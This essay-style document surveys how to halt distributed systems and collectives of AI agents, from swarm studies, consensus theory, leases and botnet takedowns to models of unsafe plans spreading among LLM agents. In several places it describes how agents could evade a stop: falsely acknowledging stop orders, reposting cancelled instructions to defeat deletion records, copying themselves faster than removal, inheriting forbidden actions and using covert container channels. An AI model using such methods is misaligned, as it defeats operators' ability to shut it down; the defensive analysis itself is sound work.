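Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square and find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it together, so it helped to keep the swarm together. When ordered to head in a direction, each robot set off with its own error and then repeatedly averaged its direction with its neighbours'. A new order reintroduced the errors, and the averaging had to start again.

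Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay each way between operator and swarm, and with the same delay plus a display predicting where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

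When the delay made people wait, their swarms held together better but found fewer targets. With the predictive display, people found about as many targets as they did without a delay, and gave a third fewer commands. The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands break up a swarm, but weaker evidence that waiting helps the mission.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the distance from the goal or to differences between robots. As an invented example, suppose a single robot halves its distance to its target every minute. It is setting off for a point 10 metres away when the operator decides that it should stop at 5 metres. If the operator changes the target at once, the robot slows down as it approaches and takes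 more than five and a half minutes to get within 10 centimetres of the new target. If the operator waits one minute, the robot is already at the 5-metre mark, and the new order keeps it there.

When many robots are adjusting to one another, the best moment for human input is much harder to see. Nagavalli and colleagues gave an algorithm for calculating it. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can also learn to come close to the best timing, especially with a display that shows the robots' progress towards agreement.

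None of this is a reason to delay an emergency stop. Walker's operators had a stop command that turned off the motors, which doesn't require the robots to agree. The danger is in correcting the swarm, because an operator who sees no change may send a second order before the first has had time to work.

### Making false reports expensive

Sometimes it is best to keep a swarm running and remove the influence of a few bad members. In a study by Strobel and colleagues, robots had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white. The correct answer was 25%, but some robots always reported 0%. These were Byzantine members, a term for members that may behave in any way, including sending false messages.

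The robots kept their reports in a blockchain, a shared record that each robot has a copy of and that changes only when a majority agrees. A program stored in the record charged 40 tokens for each report. Once it had collected as many reports as there were robots, it rejected those more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. The senders of accepted reports got their tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens charged for rejected reports. If three of 16 reports were rejected, for instance, the other 13 senders each gained about nine tokens.

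Every robot also received 20 tokens when the record reached its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th blocks of entries, and at each doubling after that. This let every robot take part at the beginning. With a new block every 15 seconds, the shortest interval the system allowed, a robot whose reports always failed had enough tokens for four reports in the first hour and only two more in the next nine hours.

The researchers tested the scheme with up to 24 real robots. Even when nine of the 24 were Byzantine, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. With a plain average of all the measurements, the error rose steadily with the number of Byzantine robots. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 percentage points. But the Byzantine robots slowed the swarm down, because it had to wait for enough valid reports.

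This is containment, since a Byzantine robot without tokens can no longer influence the estimate but can still move around. It would not stop a robot with broken motors from disrupting the swarm by standing still and flashing. The filter can also penalize honest robots. In one run, two robots that had sent inaccurate early reports earned far fewer tokens than the other honest ones, even over ten hours.

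A robot could get around this rule with a smaller lie. If it reported 10% white tiles, it would be within 20 percentage points of the truth, so once the swarm's estimate was accurate, the program would pay the robot for its misleading report. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter attackers would require more sophisticated rules, and that the record cannot be trusted if an attacker controls more than half of the robots. They also fixed the membership of each swarm at the start, which kept an attacker from adding false members.

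## Agreeing to stop across a network, and knowing that it has stopped

Engineers were working on computer networks without a central controller decades before AI agents existed. Stopping such a network involves four tasks that people often merge:

- *Spreading* a stop order to every member.
- *Agreeing* to stop, if nobody can simply order it or if the members have to act together.
- *Detecting* that all activity has ended.
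- *Preventing* a restart.

### Spreading the order

An operator can send a stop order directly to each agent, but this requires a complete list of the agents and a working connection to each one. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) describes problems Xerox had with this approach on a network whose servers kept copies of the same directory. Some messages got lost, and a server sending out a change did not always have a complete list of the others. As a backup, the servers compared their copies at night and mailed the correct entry to every server whenever two copies differed. For a directory stored at 300 sites, this could produce 90,000 messages a night, far more than the network could carry.

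Gossip needs no complete list. In its simplest form, each informed agent passes the order to one randomly chosen agent in every round. In a large group of n agents, the order reaches everyone after about

log₂(n) + ln(n) rounds

At first, nearly every message reaches an agent that hasn't received the order, so the number of informed agents doubles each round. For 1,000 agents, this phase takes about log₂(1,000), or 10 rounds. Later, most messages go to agents that already have the order. Each agent still without it has about a 37% chance (1/e) of being missed in any round, so reaching the last one takes about ln(1,000), or 7 more rounds. The total is about 17 rounds for 1,000 agents and about 34 for a million. With ten-second rounds, the order would reach 1,000 agents in about three minutes and a million in about six.

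The formula applies only if informed agents keep passing the order on. Passing it on once before shutting down is not enough. Demers and colleagues simulated 1,000 sites under several rules for when a site stops spreading an update. When each site passed the update on once and then stopped, 96% of the sites never received it, because the chain broke as soon as the update reached a site that already had it. When sites stopped only after five contacts with others that already had the update, about one site in 1,000 never received it, and the last site to receive it did so after about 18 rounds. An agent should therefore stop its work at once but leave a small program running to spread the order.

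Agents can also ask their peers whether a stop has been issued instead of waiting to be told. Suppose 10% of a large group has not heard about the stop, and every agent asks one random peer. An agent stays uninformed only if both it and the peer it asks are in that 10%, so 1% remain uninformed after one round and 0.01% after two. If each informed agent contacts one random peer instead, the share falls more slowly, to about 4% and then 1.6%. Demers and colleagues recommend asking, or exchanging news in both directions, as the backup for reaching the last few sites.

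### When agents have to stop together

An agent can obey an authorised order without consulting the others. Agreement matters when the agents have to decide for themselves whether to stop, or when stopping at different times causes damage. If one agent heats a chemical tank and another cools it, stopping only the one that cools it is worse than stopping neither.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a well-known puzzle about coordination. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B therefore sends a confirmation, but won't attack without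 knowing that it arrived, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough to guarantee a joint attack. If a plan could guarantee one after some number of deliveries, the general who sends the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general would have to attack even if the message never came. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, until B has to attack without having heard of the plan.

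This proof rules out certainty, but a high probability is often good enough. If A sends five messengers separately and each has a 10% chance of capture, all five are captured only once in 100,000 attempts. Halpern and Moses also show that many real networks can achieve weaker kinds of coordination, in which everyone acts eventually or within a fixed time of one another. That is enough for most stops, since an agent that halts a minute before the others usually does no harm. The puzzle is a serious obstacle only where a partial stop is worse than none, as with the chemical tank.

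### Why agreement can take forever

People sometimes cite a 1985 theorem as proof that a network cannot reliably agree on anything. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered a group of programs that must all choose the same answer, 0 or 1, and made these assumptions:

- Each program is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour.
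- Programs may run at any speed, and messages may take any length of time and arrive out of order.
- No program has access to a synchronised clock, so none can use a time limit.
- Every message eventually arrives, exactly once and unaltered.
- At most one program crashes. It does so without warning, and the others cannot distinguish a crashed program from a slow one.
- Both answers are possible outcomes, which rules out a rule such as "always choose 0".

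Under these conditions, any method that never produces conflicting answers has at least one possible run in which no program ever decides.

The proof first shows that some starting position can lead to either answer. Changing the programs' initial preferences one at a time can turn a position that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, so at some step, changing a single program's preference must change the outcome. But if that program crashes before sending anything, the others cannot distinguish the positions before and after the change and must reach the same answer in both, so at least one of these positions can lead to either answer. Fischer and colleagues then show that messages can always arrive in an order that leaves the outcome open for another step. This can go on forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

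Practical systems get around the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Many use time limits and treat a member as failed if it sends no messages for too long. In the best-known methods, such as Paxos and Raft, wrongly treating a slow member as failed may delay a decision but cannot produce two conflicting ones. Other systems let members make random choices, which can bring the probability of eventually deciding to 100% but does not guarantee a decision by any particular deadline.

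The theorem is therefore a weak argument that a collective can't be stopped. It covers a group that has to choose between stopping and continuing, so it doesn't apply if every agent follows a fixed rule to stop at six o'clock. But it gives designers a reason to decide beforehand what happens if the agents haven't decided by a deadline. If the default is to continue, anyone who can delay the decision can keep the collective running.

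### Members that lie

The 1985 theorem assumes honest members. A Byzantine member may tell one agent to stop and another to continue, or misreport what a third agent told it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a group without signed messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. A group of 1,000 can therefore tolerate at most 333.

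Three agents can't reliably agree on an order if one of them may lie. Suppose a coordinator gives an order to agents B and C, who then compare what they heard. Honest agents must obey an honest coordinator, and they must act the same way as each other even if the coordinator lies. B hears "stop" from the coordinator, but C reports having heard "continue". Either C is lying or the coordinator sent different orders, and B can't tell which. B has to stop, in case the coordinator is honest. But if the coordinator did send different orders, C has to continue for the same reason, so B and C are both honest and do different things.

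Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. The three agents that receive the order tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the coordinator is honest and C lies, the other two each count two reports of "stop" and one of "continue", so they both stop. If the coordinator is the liar, the three agents are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same answer.

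Digital signatures remove the limit. C can no longer invent an order because it cannot forge the coordinator's signature, and if the coordinator signs two conflicting orders, the agents can detect this by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with signatures, honest members can agree despite any number of traitors. In their scheme, lieutenants also retreat by default if no order arrives.

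### Language models that vote to stop

Language models have done badly when left to reach agreement themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on one of the whole numbers they had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. After each round they voted on whether to stop, and the game ended when two-thirds voted yes or after 50 rounds.

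Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 trials with no Byzantine agents, and only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts, in which the agents kept talking until they reached the limit. When the researchers added real Byzantine agents, a single one among eight honest agents was enough to make agreement collapse.

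Ordinary code can do much of this work. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. They then added a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before an agent saw the rest:

| Byzantine agents | Runs reaching agreement without the filter | Runs reaching agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
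| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. The Byzantine agents also had instructions to propose extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest range. Another approach gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that this relies on Byzantine agents to report their confidence honestly. In its own method, the receiving agent judges each answer instead.

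Both experiments used only small models, and current models may well agree more often. There is still little reason to let agents negotiate the end of a project in conversation when a program could count their signed votes and apply a fixed rule.

### Idle does not mean finished

Termination detection means confirming that all agents are idle and that no message still in transit can restart them. Asking every agent whether it is busy is not enough. For example, agent B might send a task to agent D and then go idle. If both are asked before the task arrives, they will truthfully answer that they are idle, but D will start work when it receives the task.

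Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, published a solution in 1980 for work that starts with one member and spreads through messages. Every message must eventually receive a return signal, and each agent counts how many of its own messages are still waiting for one. The agents follow three rules:

1. When a message wakes an idle agent, the agent remembers who sent it and holds back the return signal.
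2. If more messages arrive before it has sent that signal, the agent can acknowledge them at any time.
3. The agent signals whoever woke it only when it has finished its work, has acknowledged all other messages and is waiting for no signals itself.

In the following example, agent A starts a job and involves B, C and D. The numbers show how many return signals each agent is waiting for.

| Event | A | B | C | D |
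|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sends tasks to B and C, then goes idle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends a task to D, then goes idle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C finishes and signals A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D receives its task and asks C for help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C finishes again and signals D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D finishes and signals B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B signals A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the third event, all four agents are idle because the task B sent to D has not arrived yet. An operator who checked them then would wrongly conclude that the job was over. But A's count is still 1, because B is waiting for D and so has not signalled A. A can report that the job has ended only when its count reaches zero.

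The method works because the agents still involved form a tree with A at its root, where each agent's parent is the one that woke it. An agent can leave the tree only when it has no children, so A is always the last to finish. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that A always reports the end eventually and never too early. The method requires one return signal for every message.

An operator could use the same bookkeeping to confirm a stop. Each agent would forward the stop order to every agent it had given work to, and acknowledge the order only after halting and hearing back from all of them. If one agent crashed, the operator would never receive confirmation, which is inconvenient but safer than a false confirmation.

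False confirmations are more dangerous. A Byzantine agent can acknowledge an order to stop and keep working. Counting messages also misses anything agents pass on without sending a message, such as a note in a shared file that an agent will read tomorrow. For an unplanned collective, the operator's own infrastructure would have to count the messages.

### Keeping it stopped

Deleting an item from a network can fail because the network restores it. If one of Xerox's servers simply erased an entry, another server would copy it back the next time the two compared their data. Demers and colleagues solved this with death certificates, which are dated records that an item has been deleted. They spread like any other update, and a server with a death certificate deletes any older copy of the item that it holds or receives.

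Servers can't keep every certificate forever. If they discard certificates after 30 days, a server that has been offline for 31 may return with an old copy of a deleted item and revive it. Demers and colleagues proposed that a few randomly chosen servers keep dormant certificates for much longer. If an old copy of the item reaches one of these servers, the server reactivates the certificate and spreads it again. With ten such servers, if half of all servers in the network fail, the chance that all ten are among them is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. They calculated that Xerox's network could keep records of deletions this way for several years instead of 30 days, using the same storage.

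For AI agents, a death certificate would be a lasting record that someone has cancelled a project. An agent that found another copy of the project's instructions could see from the record that it should not resume. If the instructions were only deleted, it would have no such warning. But Xerox's servers always kept the version with the later date, so an agent could defeat the certificate by reposting old instructions under today's date. Rewriting them under a new name would also defeat it. The record would have to identify the project in a way that survives copying, and only an authorised person should be able to reinstate the project.

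Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, defined a self-stabilizing system as one that reaches a correct state after a finite number of steps, whatever state it starts in. In the simplest example, machines in a ring have to take turns to act. Each stores a number and can read the number of the neighbour on its left. One special machine may act when the two numbers are equal, by adding 1 to its own. Any other machine may act when the numbers differ, by copying its neighbour's.

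Suppose four machines, with the special one listed first, count from 0 to 3 and then start again at 0. An error has left them with the numbers 2, 0, 3, 0, so three machines can act at once. If the second machine copies its neighbour, the numbers become 2, 2, 3, 0, and two machines can act. If the third then does the same, they become 2, 2, 2, 0, and only the fourth can act. From then on, the right to act passes round the ring one machine at a time, even though no machine has detected the error or inspected the whole ring.

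Self-stabilization, as Dijkstra defined it, is not a way to halt a system, because it requires that at least one machine can always act. But the underlying idea, that a system returns to a correct state after a disturbance, can help or hinder a stop, depending on which state counts as correct. A supervising program set to keep 100 agents running will replace any that an operator removes. If the operator changes the target to zero, the program will remove any agents that someone else restarts. An operator should therefore change the target before removing the agents.

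### Stopping by silence

A lease combines several of these functions. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced it for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't change the file without that computer's approval, so the computer can safely use its copy. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. The server doesn't need a message from the computer, because the computer stops relying on its copy when the lease expires.

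For widely shared files, Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server regularly extend everyone's leases with a single broadcast. To change one of these files, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for its leases to expire. An operator could stop AI agents in a similar way. Suppose cooperative agents each need a new lease every ten minutes. When the operator stops issuing leases, all of them halt within about ten minutes, including any that a stop order could not have reached. If their renewal times are evenly spread, about half have halted after five minutes.

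The operator also learns, without any gossip or vote, when the agents have stopped. Once ten minutes have passed, plus an allowance for inaccurate clocks, no cooperative agent still has a valid lease. Restarted and newly launched agents stay idle as long as they also need leases and the issuer refuses them.

The method depends on the agents' clocks. An agent whose clock runs 1% slow will work for about six seconds too long, and one whose clock has stopped will never notice that its lease has expired. Gray and Cheriton did not design leases to withstand Byzantine members, and an agent that checks its own lease can ignore the result. Leases are much stronger when something outside the agent enforces them, such as a service that rejects expired passwords. Even then, a lease does not stop a program that the agent has launched elsewhere unless that program also needs a lease.

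Shorter leases stop agents sooner but require more renewals and leave less time to repair a fault. With ten-minute leases, 1,000 agents need fewer than two renewals a second, a trivial load. With ten-second leases, they need 100 a second, and a ten-second outage halts everything. If agents with ten-minute leases renew whenever five minutes remain, an outage of up to five minutes stops no agents, and a deliberate stop still takes no more than ten minutes.

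### Who renews

As with the drones' permission signal, the power to renew leases has to stay outside the collective. But if there is only one outside renewer, all the agents stop when it breaks down, and an attacker who captures it can keep them running against the operator's wishes.

Several parties can share the power if each renewal needs signatures from some of them. They might include the company that runs the agents, its cloud provider and an independent safety team. The table shows the options with five parties, assuming that each is independently unavailable 1% of the time:

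| Signatures needed to continue | Refusals needed to stop | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | about 1 in 20 |

Requiring every signature lets any party stop the agents by withholding its own, but if signatures are due every ten minutes, it would also cause an accidental stop every few hours. Requiring only one almost eliminates accidental stops but lets a single captured or careless party keep the agents running. Requiring three or four of five seems a sensible compromise for most purposes. The parties have to be independent, because if all five keep their keys with the same cloud company, one failure or one thief can affect them all.

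### Forged and false stops

Anything that makes a collective easier to stop also gives an attacker a way to disrupt it. Gossip carries a forged order to 1,000 agents in the same 17 rounds as a real one, and a forged death certificate could block a legitimate project for years. Signatures prevent most forgeries if ordinary code checks them before the order reaches the model. A language model that reads "the operator has cancelled this project" on a web page cannot reliably tell whether that is true.

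An attacker can also record a genuine stop order and send it again months later. Each order should therefore name the project and carry a number that agents accept only once. Renewals need the same protection. Forging a renewal may be more dangerous than forging a stop order, because it can keep a harmful collective running rather than just interrupt useful work.

Signatures don't help if an attacker blocks the renewals, much like jamming a drone swarm's signal. Longer leases and several independent routes for renewals make this harder, though longer leases also slow down a genuine stop. How much protection is worthwhile depends on what the agents do. A false stop may waste an hour of work on a software project, but it could endanger patients if the agents schedule emergency care.

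Designers could limit the harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A missed renewal or a single party's objection could trigger a pause, in which agents save their work and hand urgent tasks to people. Cancelling the project permanently and deleting its files could require signatures from three of the five parties. False alarms would then do little damage, so operators would have less reason to weaken the mechanism after the first few.

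## Removing agents faster than they spread or are replaced

An operator who can't rely on agents to obey a stop order can try to remove them, or at least cut them off from one another. Whether this works depends on how quickly the operator acts, because agents may copy themselves, a supervising program may replace them, and the remaining agents may adopt the behaviour of those removed.

### Copying and replacement

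Suppose each agent starts copies of itself at rate b and operators remove each agent at rate d, both per hour. If N agents are running, N changes at the rate (b − d)N. Starting from N₀ agents, the number after t hours is

N = N₀ e^((b − d)t)

The number falls only when d exceeds b, however many agents there were to begin with.

A single sweep achieves little against agents that copy quickly. If 1,000 agents double every hour and an operator removes 99% of them at once, the ten survivors grow back to 1,000 in log₂(100) hours, or about 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the sweep removes 99.9%, the one survivor takes about ten hours to do the same. Each tenfold reduction in survivors adds only about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

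Steady removal works better if it is fast enough. Doubling every hour corresponds to b = ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Average time before operators remove an agent | d | What happens to 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.5 | They keep growing, doubling every 3.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 | They fall to about one in 22 hours |
| 30 minutes | 2 | They fall to about one in 5 hours |

Removal that is too slow to eliminate a large group of agents can still eliminate a small one, because a few agents may all happen to be removed before they copy themselves. When the copying rate b exceeds the removal rate d, the chance that n agents die out is (d/b)ⁿ. With d = 0.5, that is 72% for a single agent, 4% for ten and practically zero for 1,000. An operator who removes all but one agent and then keeps removing agents at this rate will probably succeed, but will fail if removal stops while that agent is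 still running.

Agents can't double forever, because they run out of computers. If copying slows in proportion to the share of machines already filled, and the removal rate d is half the initial copying rate b, the population settles at half the number of agents the machines could hold. Removal that is slower than the initial copying rate therefore reduces the population but doesn't eliminate it.

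Unlike agents that spread on their own, a supervising program can launch new agents at the same rate however few are left. If it launches 100 an hour and operators remove each agent after an hour on average, the number settles at 100. Removing them ten times as fast lowers the number to ten but never keeps it at zero, so operators have to stop the supervising program.

An average removal rate can also mislead. The failures that Reid and colleagues consider include replicating populations of agents, and they point out that one organisation can reach every agent only if it governs all of them. If operators can remove agents from 60% of the machines and the agents on the rest keep doubling, the total population will grow, however quickly the operators clear the machines they control.

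### Breaking the network apart

Removing agents also removes the links that ran through them. If the joint activity needs a large connected group, an operator may be able to end the activity while many agents are still running.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and an average of four links per node. In one, they placed links at random, so most nodes had a similar number. In the other, new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few very well-connected hubs. They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

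In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of the nodes did not change this distance, because most of those nodes had few links. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled it, and removing the best-connected 18% broke the network into small pieces. In the more even network, the distance was about the same whether Albert and colleagues removed nodes at random or started with the best-connected.

Real networks with hubs were even more fragile. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing 6.7% of its pages in the same order. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports that food webs can lose about 95% of their species at random before they fragment, but only about 20% if the best-connected species go first.

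Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how much random removal a network can withstand. Let k be a node's number of links and κ the average of k² divided by the average of k. Someone who follows a random link is more likely to arrive at a node with many links, and κ is the average number of links at the node they reach. One of these is the link they came by, so κ − 1 lead onwards. If a share p of the nodes has gone, an average of (κ − 1)(1 − p) onward links still lead somewhere. The network holds together as long as this number is above 1, so it falls apart when p reaches

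1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a large random network averaging four links, the variance of k equals its mean, so the average of k² is 4² + 4 = 20. This gives κ = 20/4 = 5 and a threshold of 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Albert and colleagues reported 28% for random removal from their even network, which conflicts with this result. *Nature* published an *Erratum* to their paper in January 2001.

Hubs raise κ sharply. Suppose 99% of the agents in a large network have three links and 1% have 103. The average is still four, but κ is 28.75, and an operator removing agents at random has to remove 96% of them to break up the network. If the operator removes the hubs first, the remaining agents lose about a quarter of their links, and removing only 33% of those agents at random then breaks up the network. Cohen and colleagues estimated that random failures would have to destroy over 99% of the Internet's nodes to break it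 up. In a companion paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, they found that deliberate attacks do serious damage even before the network reaches its breaking point.

These calculations assume that nobody repairs the network, but AI agents can make new links, and other coordinators can take over, as happened among the OpenAI agents when the busiest one became less active. An operator would therefore have to remove the hubs together and quickly. The surviving agents would also keep running after the network broke up, and even a small group of them may be able to do harm.

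### What happened when police took down botnets

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. Police have taken down several botnets, and these operations are the closest real tests of stopping a large, hostile network of programs.

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that appeared in 2011, stole banking details. In *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the U.S. Department of Justice put its size at 500,000 to 1 million computers and the losses at more than $100 million. Unlike in earlier versions of Zeus, infected computers received commands from each other through a peer-to-peer network, so seizing one command server would not have been enough to stop it.

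The takeover began on 30 May 2014. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes months of technical and legal preparation beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Law Enforcement Sinkhole GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker Botnets* reported that court orders allowed the authorities to cut communications between infected machines. The orders also allowed them to redirect the machines' requests for instructions to substitute servers. These servers recorded which computers contacted them, so that internet providers and others could help the owners remove the software. The authorities did not look at the contents of the victims' computers.

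Six weeks later, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, but the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%. The operation had therefore ended the criminals' control without removing the software from most of the machines. Keeping those machines out of the criminals' control depended on the authorities keeping their server running and the criminals away from it.

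The same operation also targeted Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key. It had infected more than 234,000 computers but relied on central servers. Once investigators seized the servers, it could no longer encrypt files on newly infected machines.

Emotet, which criminals used to install other malicious software, also relied on servers, but it had hundreds of them around the world, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (January 2021) announced that investigators from eight countries had taken control of the servers. According to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, the FBI had identified about 1.6 million computers infected over the previous ten months.

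Police replaced the malicious software on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected machines downloaded as a routine update. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the file cut a machine off from the botnet but did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. Police could reach machines all over the world through the central servers without first finding each one. With GameOver Zeus, police also had to interfere with the links between the machines.

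Neither takedown was permanent. Brett Stone-Gross, a security researcher whose company assisted with the GameOver Zeus operation, warned in eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the criminals from building a new botnet. A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared in July 2014, without the peer-to-peer network. Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after its takedown, when another botnet began installing it on computers. In both cases, the takedown left behind people who could rebuild the network and still had reasons to do so.

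These cases show that people can stop a peer-to-peer network of a million machines. They are weaker evidence about AI agents. Most infected computers do nothing harmful without instructions, so cutting off their instructions is nearly as good as switching them off, but an AI agent that already has a goal can keep pursuing it without further instructions.

### When the behaviour spreads instead of the agent

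A collective can also grow without any new agents, if those already running adopt a behaviour from one another. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one affected agent passes the behaviour to before it recovers or someone removes it. If R is below 1, each wave of affected agents is smaller than the last, so the behaviour stops spreading. If R is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until too few unaffected agents are left.

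*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain how many agents could go wrong together even though each one rarely goes wrong alone. In the paper's model, an agent working on a legitimate task occasionally adopts an unsafe plan, such as taking restricted answers instead of solving the problem. Other agents then receive the plan through messages or shared files, and some follow it. An agent recovers when it corrects itself or an operator isolates or resets it, but it can be affected again. The underlying AI models don't change, because the plan exists only in the text the agents are working from.

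Large groups make the first deviation likely. If each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe plan, and 1,000 agents make 100 decisions each, the chance of at least one such plan is 63%, assuming the decisions are independent. What happens next depends on

R = λq/γ

where λ is the rate at which an affected agent passes the plan to others, q is the probability that a recipient adopts it and γ is the rate of recovery or removal. Suppose an affected agent passes on its plan six times an hour, a fifth of the recipients adopt it, and agents stay affected for half an hour on average. Then γ = 2 and R = 6 × 0.2/2 = 0.6. A single deviation affects 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents on average, counting the first. If agents stay affected for an hour instead, R is 1.2 and the plan can spread through the whole group.

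Real groups may contain several kinds of agent, running different AI models with different susceptibilities. Wu, Ying and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a matrix, K, which records how many agents of each type one affected agent of each type goes on to affect. Here is an invented example with types X and Y:

| | Caused by one affected X agent | Caused by one affected Y agent |
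|---|---|---|
| Newly affected X agents | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Newly affected Y agents | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An operator who tested each type separately would find reproduction numbers of 0.5 and 0.4 and conclude that no plan could spread far. But the two types affect each other more than they affect their own kind. If 100 agents of each type are affected, the next wave has 0.5 × 100 + 1.0 × 100 = 150 X agents and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 Y agents. The total grows from 200 to 250, then 305, then about 375. In the long run it grows by a constant factor per wave, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the reproduction number of the mixed group:

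R = ½[0.5 + 0.4 + √((0.5 − 0.4)² + 4 × 1.0 × 0.6)] ≈ 1.23

Doubling the recovery rate halves the time each agent stays affected, which halves every number in the table. R falls to about 0.61, and successive waves shrink from 200 to 125, 76 and 47. The operator could instead keep the recovery rate the same and cut transmission from X to Y by a little more than half, which brings R just below 1. Keeping the two types completely apart reduces R to 0.5.

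### How much of the model has evidence behind it

Wu, Ying and colleagues built 20 simulated work scenarios to test how readily agents follow an unsafe plan. They gave an agent a normal task, a direct harmful request, or unfinished work in which an earlier agent was about to do something forbidden. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue.

Across the four AI models in the main test, agents took the forbidden action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and 40% to 95% of inherited ones. They took it more often when they inherited the work than when someone asked them directly. One model, for example, obeyed 20% of the direct requests but completed 55% of the inherited actions. So a test of direct requests would have underestimated how easily these models pick up bad behaviour from other agents.

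If these figures approximate q, affected agents have to be stopped before they pass their plan to an average of 2.5 others each for the most resistant model, or about one each for the least resistant, which would require very fast containment. The figures are only a rough guide because each model attempted each scenario once per condition, and a modified AI model wrote the unsafe histories, which weren't collected from real failures. An agent that completes a forbidden action also doesn't necessarily pass the plan on.

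Wu, Ying and colleagues also looked for unintended ways agents could communicate. In one common set-up for testing coding agents, they passed three fresh markers between two supposedly separate containers. Removing the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer without stopping that container from doing its own work. The test used no AI model, so it shows that a channel existed but not that agents would find it. Nobody has yet measured λ, γ or R in a working group of agents, and the experiments did not follow a plan from one agent to a second and then a third.

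### Quarantine

Isolating a randomly chosen share of the agents ends an epidemic with reproduction number R if that share is larger than 1 − 1/R. This threshold is about 18% for the mixed group, where R is 1.23, and 80% when R is 5. The formula for breaking up a network has the same form, because an epidemic continues and a network stays connected only if each agent reached leads, on average, to at least one more.

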